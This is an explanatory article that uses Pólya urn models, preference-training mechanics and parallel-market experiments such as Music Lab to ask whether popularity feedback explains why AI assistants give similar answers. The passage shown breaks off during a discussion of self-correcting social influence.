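# Do Pólya urn dynamics explain why AI assistants give similar answers?

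## Popularity feedback, Pólya urns and how an AI assistant is made

A Pólya urn is a random process in which each outcome makes the same outcome more likely next time. Someone draws a coloured ball from an urn, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. The mathematician George Pólya used the model for, among other things, the spread of infectious disease, where each case makes further cases more likely. Pemantle (2007), in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, notes that researchers in many fields have since rediscovered the model's behaviour under names such as "lock-in".

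The Pólya urn might have a new use in explaining the behavior of AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies can record which answers people like and use those records to shape what the assistant produces next. This loop is called popularity feedback, in which past choices of an option make a system more likely to show or generate it again, or people more likely to choose it again. If users' preferences feed back into an assistant this way, will everyone end up with the same few answers?

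Assistants could also give similar answers without Pólya urn dynamics. Most users may prefer one answer, and consistent selection for it would make it the most common whatever happened early on. Or the models may have been more likely to give that answer from the start because they were trained on much the same text. Either of these causes can make an assistant repeat itself, as urn dynamics can, so repetition alone is poor evidence for the urn explanation.

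### Six draws from an urn

Start with one red ball and one black ball. Here is one possible run.

| Draw | Red and black before | Chance of red | Colour drawn | Share of red after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 1/2 | red | 67% |
| 2 | 2 and 1 | 2/3 | red | 75% |
| 3 | 3 and 1 | 3/4 | black | 60% |
| 4 | 3 and 2 | 3/5 | red | 67% |
| 5 | 4 and 2 | 2/3 | red | 71% |
| 6 | 5 and 2 | 5/7 | red | 75% |

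Red now makes up three quarters of the urn by chance, and the same run with the colours swapped was equally likely. Early draws change the shares more than late ones. The first draw moved red's share by 17 percentage points and the sixth by about 4; in an urn of a thousand balls, a single draw moves it by less than a tenth of a point. An accidental early lead therefore tends to last, and two urns that start alike can end up with different colours in the majority, an effect called path dependence.

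Six heads in six tosses of a fair coin have a chance of 1 in 64, but six reds in six draws from the urn have a chance of 1 in 7 (1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5 × 5/6 × 6/7). Every other number of reds, from none to five, also has a chance of 1 in 7. *Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition* (2014) gives the general result that red's share has a uniform distribution after any number of draws, so lopsided urns are as common as balanced ones. In the long run, the share settles at a random level.

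On average, though, the leading colour's share stays the same after each draw. If the urn holds two red balls and one black, the next share of red is 3/4 with probability 2/3 and 1/2 with probability 1/3, which averages to the current share of 2/3. The extra balls preserve a lead that arose by chance, but they don't push the share towards either colour.

Network scientists call a close relative of this rule preferential attachment. For example, a new web page links to existing pages in proportion to the links they already have. Such models usually keep adding new options, whereas the urn above always has two colours. Udny Yule used the idea in 1925 to explain why a few genera of plants hold so many species, and Derek de Solla Price applied it to scientific citations in 1976. The Matthew effect, a term from the sociologists Robert Merton and Harriet Zuckerman, is more loosely related. It describes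 people giving a famous scientist more credit than an obscure one for similar work. This involves a judgement about reputation, while the urn rule uses only a count.

### How an assistant is made

An AI assistant is built on a large language model, a program that generates text one small piece at a time. Its makers start with pretraining, in which they run the model over huge amounts of text and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, so that it gets better at predicting the next word. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early in training, the model's guesses are close to random. After enough text, it is more likely to predict "right", "around" or "back". OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both list publicly available internet content among their sources, so their models can share habits of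 phrasing before receiving any feedback from users.

A pretrained model continues text, and post-training teaches it to answer questions helpfully. Much of post-training is preference training, in which, as Anthropic describes it, the model writes several responses to one prompt and human reviewers judge them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two stages. The company first trains the model on examples of ideal responses written by humans or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, a set of signals assigns each answer a number called the reward, and an update to the weights makes high-reward answers more likely and low-reward answers less likely. The reward often comes from a second model trained to imitate people's judgements. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* outlines the same two stages for Claude Sonnet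 5.5, released in September 2026.

To answer a question, the trained model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. This process, called sampling, is why the same question can get different answers. Two common settings, temperature and top-p, can reduce this variety without any feedback. A low temperature concentrates the draws on the most likely words. A top-p of 0.9 restricts them to the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to at least 90%, so a rare word may never appear even though the model gives it some probability.

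Sampling alone is like drawing a ball and putting it back without adding another. Ten thousand people can ask for a metaphor about time without changing the model's weights. An extra ball goes in only if some other part of the product keeps count or the company trains a new version. New versions come often enough for that to matter. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly a year. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 is dated 28 May, and its *System Card* (2026) for the successor, Opus 5, followed eight weeks later. In urn terms, the new balls would go in by the batch, after many draws from unchanged contents.

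### Where popularity could enter

Ranking candidate answers could come closest to the urn. A service can have the model write several answers and show the one that a program ranks highest. If the program ranks answers by how often users have picked similar ones, a river metaphor that users picked often yesterday ranks higher today, so more people see it and pick it. If the program ranks by a fixed score for accuracy, users' picks don't affect the ranking, so there is no popularity feedback even if the same answer wins every time.

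Something similar could happen when an assistant recommends things that already exist, such as hotels or news articles. According to OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, the system may select products based on price, reviews and responses the model generated before considering new search results. It can also label a product "Most popular". This would create a feedback loop if products the assistant often shows sold more, gathered more reviews and so looked better in the next search. Here the count would be stored outside the model, in shops and on review sites, and could grow between model versions.

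Preference training on ratings is harder to classify. The raters may be paid reviewers or, as in one ChatGPT update of April 2025, ordinary users pressing thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Whether the training resembles a Pólya urn depends on how the ratings are combined. If one answer has 9 likes from 10 showings and another has 600 from 1,000, training on total likes favours the second because it was shown more often, which is popularity feedback. Training on the average favours the first, and the effect of early luck fades as ratings accumulate. However, an unlucky start can still eliminate an answer if the model stops producing it, because it then receives no more ratings. Shared taste among raters can make answers similar even without popularity feedback. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it reported that the model was too wordy and overused certain phrases, and attributed this partly to trainers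 who preferred longer answers.

Developers can also retrain a model on outputs that users kept or shared. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which users select, rate, edit or repost what a model generates, and the surviving outputs become training data for the next model. In the paper's mathematical version, a user sees several candidates each round and is more likely to pick one that is closer to current taste. An answer can therefore gain either because the current model generates it more often, making it a candidate more often, or because people like it better. The developer can also mix in reference data, a fixed stock of material from outside the loop, and the long-run result depends heavily on how much is added.

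A loop of this kind can arise without anyone planning it, because OpenAI trains on public posts and people post ChatGPT's answers in public. But OpenAI also removes duplicate content from its training data, and Anthropic says it may do the same. An urn process depends on how many times each answer appears, and deleting word-for-word copies removes much of that count, although paraphrases could still get through.

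### Three meanings of homogenisation

Homogenisation is a fall in the variety of outputs, and studies differ in whose outputs they compare. One assistant, asked ten times to name a kitten, might answer Luna eight times. This would be homogenisation within an assistant, which Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) call intra-model repetition in *Artificial Hivemind*.

They distinguish it from similarity between assistants. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and OpenAI's GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked for a short description of a range of slim iPhone cases.

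Homogenisation among users concerns what people themselves go on to write or make. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) defines it as reduced diversity across users' outputs. If thirty pupils each consult an assistant about the same essay, every essay may improve while their themes and examples become more alike. An experiment by Doshi and Hauser, summarised in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026), found that story ideas from an AI raised the rated creativity of individual stories but made stories by different writers more alike. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports randomised controlled trials in which language models also made people's writing more uniform.

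An assistant can repeat itself without agreeing with other assistants. If one always compared time to a river, another to a thief and a third to a weaver, each would be completely repetitive, but no two would give the same answer. Users' writing would look varied if people were spread across all three assistants, and monotonous if they all used one. Separate urns tend to develop different favourites, as these assistants do. They therefore do not easily explain why rival assistants agree on the river, unless something links the urns.

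*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) argues that whether similar answers are a problem depends on the task. Answers to 17 times 6, for instance, should all be the same.

### Measuring sameness

Suppose an assistant chooses among four metaphors for time: river, thief, weaver and fire. Two copies of it start alike and then develop separately in parallel worlds, A and B. In world A, the river ends up with 70% of the choices and the others with 10% each. In world B, the thief ends up with 70% and the others with 10% each.

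The Gini coefficient measures concentration within one world. It is the average difference in share between two options, rescaled so that 0 means perfect equality and 1 means extreme inequality. With only four options the maximum is 0.75, and it approaches 1 as options are added. Worlds A and B both score 0.45, even though different options lead in them, because the coefficient does not depend on which option leads.

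Unpredictability is the difference in an option's share between two worlds, averaged over every pair of worlds and then over all the options. River and thief each differ by 60 percentage points between worlds A and B, and weaver and fire don't differ, so unpredictability is 30 points. If river had won 70% in both worlds, unpredictability would be zero, but the Gini coefficient would still be 0.45. High concentration with low unpredictability points to a shared taste or a shared starting point, while high values of both point to early luck. Salganik, Dodds and Watts applied both measures to songs in an online experiment with parallel worlds, described in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. Small groups differ somewhat by chance alone, so they used as their baseline the differences between random halves of a group whose members had chosen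 without seeing anyone else's choices.

Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is the average logarithm of the ratio between each option's probability in the first set and its probability in the second, weighted by the probabilities in the first set. Identical sets have a divergence of zero. World A's divergence is about 0.64 bits from an even split among the four metaphors, and about 1.68 bits from world B. The order matters, so the even split's divergence from world A is slightly different, at 0.62 bits. In preference training, developers often use this measure to track or limit how far a model has moved from its starting point.

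All of this assumes that options can be counted, which is hard with free text because two answers may express the same idea in different words. Researchers often measure semantic similarity instead. A program converts each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents a direction, so that texts with related meanings point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. Jiang and colleagues reported how often similarity exceeded levels such as 0.8.

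Such scores are easy to misread because two answers can score as similar simply by responding to the same prompt, as when one calls time a river and another calls it a thief. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found a median score of about 0.11 for pairs of answers to unrelated prompts, but 0.70 to 0.72 for pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers sorted the ideas.

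## What urn mathematics proves about popularity and concentration

Once researchers have sorted answers into options and counted them, urn models give exact predictions about each option's share. These predictions depend on how an option's popularity affects future choices. The classic urn, which adds one ball per draw, concentrates choices less than its rich-get-richer reputation suggests.

### The classic urn settles at a random level

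A pick leaves an option's expected share unchanged in any classic urn. If the option has weight w out of a total of W, its chance of gaining the new ball is w/W, so its expected share after the pick is (w + w/W)/(W + 1), which simplifies to w/W. The same is true of every later pick, so an option with 20% of the starting weight still has an expected share of 20% after a million picks. *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (Van Hentenryck, Abeliuk and colleagues, 2018) applies this argument to markets where buyers see past purchases of equally good products.

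The actual shares settle at a random level whose distribution depends on the starting weights. With two colours, it is a Beta distribution with those two weights as its parameters. With more colours, it is the Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta to many options. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the Beta is uniform, so all final shares are equally likely. An urn that starts with ten of each usually settles nearer an even split, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. If red starts with two balls and black with one, red still ends up in the minority a quarter of the time.

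The sum of squared shares is a convenient measure of concentration. With ten options, it equals 0.10 when all shares are equal and 1 when one option has everything. If every option starts with weight a, the sum's expected long-run value is (1 + a)/(1 + 10a).

| Starting weight of each option (a) | Expected sum of squared shares |
|---|---|
| Very large | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 |

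The formula holds because the probability of a sequence of draws doesn't depend on their order. Starting from one red and one black ball, red-red-black has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, and red-black-red has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4. Both equal 1/12. Any two picks, however far apart, therefore match with the same probability as the first two. After the first pick, the chosen option has weight 1 + a out of a total of 1 + 10a, so its chance of being picked again is (1 + a)/(1 + 10a). In the long run, the chance that two picks match is the sum of the options' squared shares.

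When the starting weight a is small, one pick counts for a lot. At a = 0.1, the first pick makes its option eleven times as heavy as each rival. Even then, every option keeps a positive share in the limit, so none gains a monopoly. With ten options and a = 1, the largest share averages 29%. Adding more options at one ball each reduces the leader's share, and *Tails of explosive birth processes and applications to non-linear Pólya urns* (2024) notes that in large systems of this kind no option wins a significant share. With 1,000 options, the leader averages about 0.75%. These results assume a fixed set of options; urns that admit new ones follow different rules.

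The same symmetry makes the urn hard to detect. Franchini (2025) points out in *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* that draws from an urn with one ball of each colour follow the same probability law as repeated tosses of a coin whose hidden bias was chosen once at random. Suppose river metaphors settle at 70% of the choices on one service. Either popularity feedback or a fixed 70% preference for rivers could have produced that record, and no analysis of the record alone can tell which did. Telling them apart requires parallel copies of the service or an intervention in its counts.

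### Steeper and flatter feedback

The classic rule makes an option's chance of being picked next proportional to its count of past picks. A more general rule makes the chance proportional to that count raised to a power, called the reinforcement exponent. Suppose one option has 60 picks and the other has 40. With an exponent of 1, the leader's chance of the next pick is 60%, so its share stays the same on average. With an exponent of 2, the odds are 3,600 to 1,600 and the leader's chance is 69%, so its share tends to grow. With an exponent of 1/2, the leader's chance is only 55%, so its share tends to shrink.

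*Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback* (Gottfried and Grosskinsky, 2023) describes how the shares of equally good options behave in the long run. If the exponent is between 0 and 1, the shares become equal, whatever the starting counts. If it is exactly 1, they settle at the random Dirichlet limit. If it is above 1, then from some point on one option receives every pick, and early luck helps to decide which option that is.

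A model with clocks shows why the boundary lies at 1. Each option has its own clock, which rings whenever the option gains a pick. At a count of k, the wait for the next ring is random, with an average of 1 divided by k to the power of the exponent. The order in which the clocks ring then reproduces the urn exactly. With an exponent of 2, the average waits are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, which add up to about 1.64. A clock can therefore ring infinitely often in a finite time, and once one does, the other options stay at the counts they have reached. With an exponent of 1, the average waits are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and their sum grows without limit. No clock then rings infinitely often in a finite time, so every option keeps gaining picks.

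A monopoly can form very quickly. If two options start with one ball each and the exponent is 2, whichever option wins the first pick has a 54% chance of winning every later one. Small leads also matter in established markets. A theorem in Gottfried and Grosskinsky's review implies that, with the same exponent, an option leading by 1,013 picks to 987 has roughly an 84% chance of an eventual monopoly.

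When the exponent is below 1, shares can become equal extremely slowly. For exponents between 1/2 and 1, the gap from equal shares shrinks as n to the power of the exponent minus 1, where n is the number of picks. With an exponent of 0.9, n must grow 1,024-fold to halve the gap. The leader also changes only finitely often, so one that got ahead by chance can stay first forever, even as its advantage in share shrinks to zero. In a record of ordinary length, an exponent of 0.9 would be hard to distinguish from 1.

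### Any curve of influence

Popularity can also affect choices through functions other than powers. In 1980, Hill, Lane and Sudderth studied an urn in which the chance of drawing a colour can be almost any function of its current share. The share tends to rise when this chance exceeds it and fall when the chance is lower. If the function is continuous, the share converges to a point where the two are equal. On a graph of chance against share, these are the points where the curve meets the diagonal. Reading from left to right, points where the curve crosses from above the diagonal to below attract the share, and points where it crosses from below to above repel it.

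The classic urn's curve is the diagonal, so the share can settle at any value. An exponent of 2 gives an S-shaped curve that meets the diagonal at 0, 1/2 and 1. The crossing at 1/2 is unstable, so the share can settle only at 0 or 1, where one color has a monopoly.

People can favor popular products without producing lock-in. If the curve relating a product's share to its chance of being chosen next rises but crosses the diagonal only once, every starting share leads to the same result and an artificial lead fades. Lock-in requires a curve steep enough to create several stable resting points. Franchini describes a model in which each new customer asks three randomly drawn earlier customers which of two products they chose. The newcomer adopts the majority's product with a fixed probability and otherwise adopts the other one. If that probability is below 5/6, the market settles at an even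 split. At 0.9 it settles near 85% to 15%, and from a small start early chance decides which product gets the 85%, so the outcome is path-dependent even though the losing product survives.

The economist W. Brian Arthur used similar urns to model competition between technologies that improve as more people adopt them. In Arthur (1989), *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, random early events can lock an economy into a technology that isn't the most efficient, and ordinary taxes or subsidies may not easily dislodge it. An earlier working paper, Arthur (1983), *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, argues that the overall result can be inefficient even if every individual chooses rationally. Popularity feedback could entrench a mediocre answer in the same way, but only if the curve of influence has the right shape.

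### When one option is better

Suppose now that an option's chance of being picked next is proportional to its quality times its count, where quality is whatever makes people choose one option more often than another that is equally popular. In the long run, the best option's share of picks then approaches 100%, whatever the starting counts, as long as it starts with at least one ball.

Van Hentenryck and colleagues model a market in which people try a product before deciding whether to buy it. The chance that someone tries a product depends on its position in a list, its initial appeal and its past purchases. Its quality is the chance that someone who tries it will buy it. They prove that if the list ranks products by quality, the best one ends up with the entire market with probability 1. Concentration is then as high as it can be, but separate runs of the market all end up with the same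 winner. They offer this as a counterexample to the idea that social influence necessarily makes markets unpredictable.

The theorem describes the limit, which can take many picks to approach. If two options have qualities of 10 and 9 and start with one ball each, the weaker option's count grows roughly as the stronger one's count to the power 0.9, so the gap opens slowly. After a million picks, the weaker option still leads in about one in five worlds. Researchers who compared the worlds at that point would see substantial path dependence, although it would eventually disappear.

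The reinforcement exponent changes how much a small difference in quality matters:

| Reinforcement exponent | Long-run share with equal quality | Long-run share of quality 10 against quality 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no popularity feedback) | 50% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 55% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 74% |
| 1 | Random | 100% |
| 2 | 0% or 100% | 0% or 100% |

When the feedback exponent is below 1, popularity feedback amplifies differences in quality, but luck doesn't affect the long-run shares. A slight preference that would give an option 53% of independent choices can give it a long-run share of 74% every time the process is run. At 1, the better option always wins. Above 1, Gottfried and Grosskinsky show that the winner is random, although quality still affects the odds.

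When the exponent is above 1, higher quality can make up for a deficit in popularity, but the deficit it can overcome shrinks as the exponent rises. Once many people have chosen, the better option will very probably win if its share is above a tipping point. For options with qualities of 10 and 9, that point is 47% with an exponent of 2 and 26% with an exponent of 1.1. If chances grow exponentially with the count, a large early lead decides the winner regardless of fixed differences in quality.

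### When some people ignore popularity

In most markets, some people choose without looking at what others have chosen. Suppose a fraction e of picks ignore popularity and the rest follow the classic urn. The independent picks pull each option towards the share it would have if nobody could see popularity, which we can call its independent share. In the long run every option settles at that share, so parallel worlds end up with the same shares.

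The return is slow when e is small. If an option is d percentage points above its independent share, its chance of the next pick is e times d points below its current share. After n picks, one more moves the share by about 1/n. Each pick therefore shrinks the expected deviation by a fraction of about e/n, so over time it falls in proportion to n to the power −e, which matches the result in Franchini. Halving the deviation takes twice as many picks if everyone chooses independently, four times as many if half do, and 1,024 times as many if one in ten does.

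For example, suppose an option has 80% of the first 100 picks but would get 50% if everyone chose independently. If one pick in ten is independent, its expected share is still 65% after 102,400 picks and 57.5% after about 105 million. Chance differences between parallel worlds fade at the same slow rate whenever fewer than half of the picks are independent. A small minority of independent choosers therefore changes the theorem's long-run conclusion but has little effect on what a typical experiment could measure.

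Stronger feedback can keep a market concentrated in the long run even when some picks are independent. Suppose the feedback exponent is 2 and the independent picks split evenly between two options. If 10% of picks are independent, the market still settles near 95% to 5%, and which option leads depends on chance. At 30%, it settles near 82% to 18%. It returns to an even split only when at least half the picks are independent. Franchini describes a similar effect in a model of wealth, where a fixed wage counteracts the tendency of existing wealth to attract more. For two equally able people with equal wages, wages stabilise an even split if the exponent multiplied by the non-wage fraction of new wealth is below 1.

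### Lists ranked by popularity

Online services often use popularity to decide which items people see, then let them choose. Gaeta, Garetto and colleagues (2022), in *Reconciling the Quality vs Popularity Dichotomy in Online Cultural Markets*, model this as an urn. The catalogue has a fixed number of items, and all users agree on their quality. The service draws K items at random for each user, who inspects them and picks the best. An item's chance of being drawn is proportional to its popularity rank raised to a negative power. An exponent of 0 ignores popularity, and more negative exponents favour the top of the ranking more strongly.

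Unlike the reinforcement exponent, this ranking exponent acts on rank, so an item in first place gets the same advantage whether it leads by one pick or by a million. The system therefore settles into one of a limited number of stable orders, and the order by quality may or may not be the only one.

If the lists ignore popularity, each user needs to inspect only two items for the best item to collect the most picks, because it wins every comparison it appears in. But for ranking exponents above 0 and up to 1, the number of items each user must inspect grows without limit as the catalogue grows. Gaeta and colleagues call this the harmful regime. In their example of a video service with 100 titles, each user must inspect at least nine when the exponent is about 0.5.

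A large number of mediocre items can keep the best one out of first place. Suppose the second-best film is in first place, the best is in second, and users inspect two of the 100 titles with an exponent of 0.5. The two films appear together in only about 0.4% of lists. In almost every other list that contains one of them, users pick it over a weaker film. The second-best film appears more often because it ranks higher, so it gets about 10% of all picks, against 7.5% for the best film, and stays in first place.

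Exponents above 1 fall in what the researchers call the benign regime. The number of items that users must inspect stays bounded, and usually small, however large the catalogue is. With an exponent of 3 in the same example, the two films appear together in about 61% of lists. The best film wins all of those comparisons and soon overtakes its rival. The drawback is concentration, because the best film then takes most of the market.

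In simulations where every item starts equally popular, wrong orders appear about as often as the correct one when users inspect too few items. With ten items, an exponent of 1 and each user inspecting two, Gaeta and colleagues find four stable orders, which differ only among the top three items. Popularity ranking in this model still keeps poor items out of the top places, so the errors are mostly among the good ones.

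Users who take the current bestseller do more harm. Even if the lists ignore popularity, a small share of such users can keep the wrong title on top. For example, if there are 100 titles and everyone else inspects nine, the second-best title can hold first place once about 0.7% of users take the bestseller. If the lists are ranked by popularity and at least half of users take the bestseller, the right order isn't guaranteed however many titles the other users inspect, because the current leader receives at least half of all picks whatever its quality.

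The model assumes that users always recognise the best item in front of them. When Gaeta and colleagues gave different groups of users different tastes, the number of stable orders still fell as users inspected more items, but generally more slowly.

### Four tests for popularity feedback

These results suggest four tests for distinguishing popularity feedback from steady selection of what users prefer and from causes that all systems share from the start.

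| Test | Popularity feedback | Steady selection of what users prefer | Causes shared from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does concentration rise over time? | Yes, if feedback is strong enough | Yes | No, it is high from the outset |
| Do parallel systems develop different favourites? | Yes, if feedback is strong enough | No | No |
| Does an arbitrary early lead persist? | Yes, though it may fade slowly | No | No |
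| Does stronger feedback increase the effect? | Yes, including differences between systems | Concentration may rise, but the favourites stay the same | No |

Rising concentration is the weakest test of urn dynamics because selection for quality also produces it. In a classic urn that starts with one ball for each of ten options, the expected sum of squared shares rises from 0.10 to 0.18, while selection for quality can raise it to 1. A rise does count against an explanation based only on a fixed shared cause, such as training on the same text, but researchers would need to check that the text hadn't changed between versions.

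Divergence between parallel systems is more informative, provided that the systems start alike and don't share counts or training data afterwards. Two services that use the same popularity records are effectively one urn and would develop the same favourite. The comparison also needs a baseline of independent choices, like the one Salganik, Dodds and Watts used. If the systems don't diverge, that counts against strong feedback amplifying early random differences, but feedback with an exponent below 1 could still be amplifying a preference common to all of them.

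Researchers can test whether early leads persist by giving one to a randomly chosen option. Suppose ten options start with one ball each and the chosen option gets five more. It then has 6 of the 15 balls, and in a classic urn its expected share of new picks stays at 40% indefinitely. If picks instead come from steady selection without popularity feedback, or from a shared cause, the added balls have no effect on new picks. Researchers must count only new picks, because the added balls would otherwise make the option look popular for a while even if everyone ignored them. They should also track the lead over time, because the mixed urn and the quality-weighted urn can both preserve an accidental lead for many thousands of picks before it disappears.

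The dose test varies the strength of the feedback, such as by displaying popularity more prominently or giving it more weight in the ranking. If parallel worlds differ more at higher doses, that is better evidence of luck than higher concentration alone, because feedback can turn a 53% preference into a 74% share in every world. The effect need not grow steadily with the dose. In Gaeta and colleagues' model, a moderate ranking exponent can leave the wrong item on top when either a zero exponent or a high one would put the best item first.

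## Experiments in parallel markets, with people and with language models

In Music Lab, an online experiment by Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 14,341 people chose among 48 songs by little-known bands. The researchers ran several copies of the same market at once to see whether popularity feedback leads identical markets to different favourites. Twenty years later, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues rebuilt the experiment with language models in place of people (*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, 2026).

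### Songs in eight parallel worlds

Salganik and colleagues recruited most of their participants from a website popular with American teenagers. They drew the bands at random from a music-hosting site and dropped any that had toured widely or attracted many visitors. A college radio DJ and the music editor of the teenagers' website recognised none of the remaining bands or songs.

Each participant saw a menu of all 48 songs. Participants clicked on a song to hear it, then rated it from one to five stars and could download it. They could stop whenever they liked. On average they listened to just under four songs, but the median participant listened to one and downloaded none.

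The researchers assigned a fifth of the participants to an independent world, where they could not see other people's choices. They split the rest at random among eight influence worlds, where the menu also showed how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. All counts started at zero. A song's share of downloads in the independent world measures its intrinsic appeal, which is how often people choose it without seeing what others chose.

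The team ran this design twice, as Salganik and Watts (2009) describe in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*. In the grid experiment, 7,149 people saw the songs in three columns, in an order shuffled for each person. In the list experiment, another 7,192 people saw a single column. The most downloaded song was at the top of that column in the influence worlds, while the order was shuffled in the independent world.

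| Result | Grid, shuffled order | List, ranked by downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient, independent world | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Gini coefficient, eight influence worlds | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |
| Chance of hearing the most popular song | About 20% | Almost 50% |
| Chance of hearing a song of middling popularity | About 7% | About 5% |

Downloads were more concentrated in every influence world than in its independent world, and more concentrated in every ranked-list world than in any grid world. In both experiments, a song's share of downloads also differed more between influence worlds than between random halves of the independent world. Visible download counts therefore made the outcome less predictable as well as less equal.

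Intrinsic appeal still mattered. The most appealing songs never did very badly and the least appealing never became big hits, but songs in between could end up almost anywhere. Salganik and Watts calculated that, in the list experiment, knowing every song's intrinsic appeal reduced the error in predicting market shares by only 16%, compared with guessing that all songs would do equally well.

### What ranking added

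Unpredictability was about 50% higher in the list experiment than in the grid experiment. If the two set-ups were equally unpredictable, a difference that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time, so the evidence is suggestive but falls short of the usual standard. The rise in concentration is much clearer, with the average Gini coefficient in the influence worlds going from about 0.34 in the grid experiment to about 0.50 in the list experiment.

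Ranking may not explain the whole rise, because the layout and the participants changed at the same time. Participants were 36% female in the grid experiment and 74% female in the list experiment, because the researchers recruited from different parts of the website. Salganik and colleagues doubted that this affected their findings much. The layout did have an effect. Salganik and Watts think the single column spread listening more evenly across songs, which would explain why the independent world's Gini coefficient fell from 0.24 to 0.19.

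One way to allow for this is to compare each set of influence worlds with its own independent world. The Gini coefficient was then about 0.10 higher with counts in a shuffled grid and about 0.31 higher with counts in a ranked list, a gap too large for the change in the baseline to explain. But counts might have a stronger effect in a single column than in a grid even when the order is random, and the researchers had no shuffled list with counts to test this. They also had no ranked list without counts, which would have shown how much of the effect came from position alone.

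A song's position in the list probably explains much of it. When Hashemi and colleagues reanalysed the Music Lab data, they found that people in the independent world strongly favoured songs near the top of the list, even though the order was random. Ranking the list by popularity gives this advantage to whichever song is already ahead, instead of spreading it across all the songs as shuffling does.

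*Measuring and Optimizing Cultural Markets* (Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues, 2018) uses a model of Music Lab that separates the two effects. A song's chance of being heard is proportional to the visibility of its position multiplied by a weight, which combines the song's initial appeal with its downloads so far. Suppose two songs have weights of 60 and 40, and the top position is twice as visible as the one below. If the order is shuffled, the leader gets 75% of the listens when it is on top (odds of 120 to 40) and 43% when it is not (60 to 80). Its average share is 59%, close to its 60% share of the weight, so its lead barely changes. If the leader is always on top, it gets 75% every time. Ranking therefore extends a lead that shuffling would roughly preserve.

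Popularity seems to have worked mainly by affecting which songs people listened to. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, reanalysed the Music Lab data as two decisions, whether to listen to a song and whether to download it afterwards. They concluded that other people's choices affected only the decision to listen. Lynn, Walker and Peterson (2016), in *Is Popular More Likeable?*, found a partial exception in another experimental music market, where popularity made people like a song more, but only if it was of lower quality.

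If popularity mostly affects listening, people who listen to more songs should depend less on it. A third Music Lab experiment fits this idea. Salganik and Watts recruited 2,930 people, who were older and more international than the earlier participants, and showed them the same ranked list. These people listened to about twice as many songs as the earlier participants. Concentration in the influence worlds was similar to that in the earlier list experiment, but unpredictability was lower, and knowing the songs' intrinsic appeal now reduced forecasting error by 38%. The researchers suspect that the extra listening kept appealing songs from going unnoticed. However, the experiment had only two influence worlds, and its participants differed from the earlier ones in taste as well as in how much they listened.

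### Artificial head starts

Music Lab let early leads arise by chance. Other researchers created them deliberately, which is a more direct test of whether a lead lasts.

In an experiment published in 2008, Salganik and Watts let two music markets run for a while and then reversed the popularity counts. The most downloaded song swapped counts with the least downloaded one, the second with the 47th, and so on. Later participants saw the false ranking and could not tell that it was false. The swap shifted downloads towards the songs it had promoted, but the original favourites soon began to recover. The song that had been first was now at the bottom of a list that people had to scroll through. Even so, by the second half of the period after the swap, it was level with the song that had been last in one market, with 75 downloads to 74, and well ahead in the other, with 99 to 58.

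Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tested a much smaller intervention in 2013. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* reports that they randomly gave more than 100,000 new comments on a discussion website one extra positive vote, one extra negative vote or no extra vote. An extra positive vote made further positive votes more likely. An extra negative vote led to more negative votes, but also to enough positive ones to cancel them out. A model that used the same strength of feedback for positive and negative votes would therefore fit the readers' behaviour badly.

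In 2014 van de Rijt and three colleagues picked projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter that had received no money and gave each zero, one or four donations. Projects given four donations went on to attract about eight times as many further donations as projects given none, but only 1.9 times as many as projects given one, and that last difference was not statistically significant. The early donations had no detectable effect on how many projects reached their funding goals. On a product review site, reviews given four early positive ratings received only about 1.2 times as many further ratings as reviews given none.

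The Kickstarter figures allow a rough comparison with the urn. If one project has four donations and another has one, later donations in a classic urn would on average keep that 4 to 1 ratio. The observed ratio was 1.9 to 1, which corresponds to a reinforcement exponent of about 0.5, at which accidental leads fade. This is only an analogy, because the projects had different backers and were not competing for a fixed number of donations.

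### Why human markets drift back

Van de Rijt (2019) found similar fading leads across six sets of earlier experiments in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*. He argued that a market can lock in on a worse option only if a majority for that option persuades an equal or larger majority of the next people to choose it. In urn theory, this is the condition that the curve of influence must reach or cross the diagonal.

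Van de Rijt found that people's responses were almost always weaker than the signal they saw, so an undeserved lead tended to shrink.

| Choice | Option's share of earlier choices | Its share of the next choices |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing which of two urns a ball came from | 90% | 77% |
| The same, with a smaller majority | 64% | 57% |
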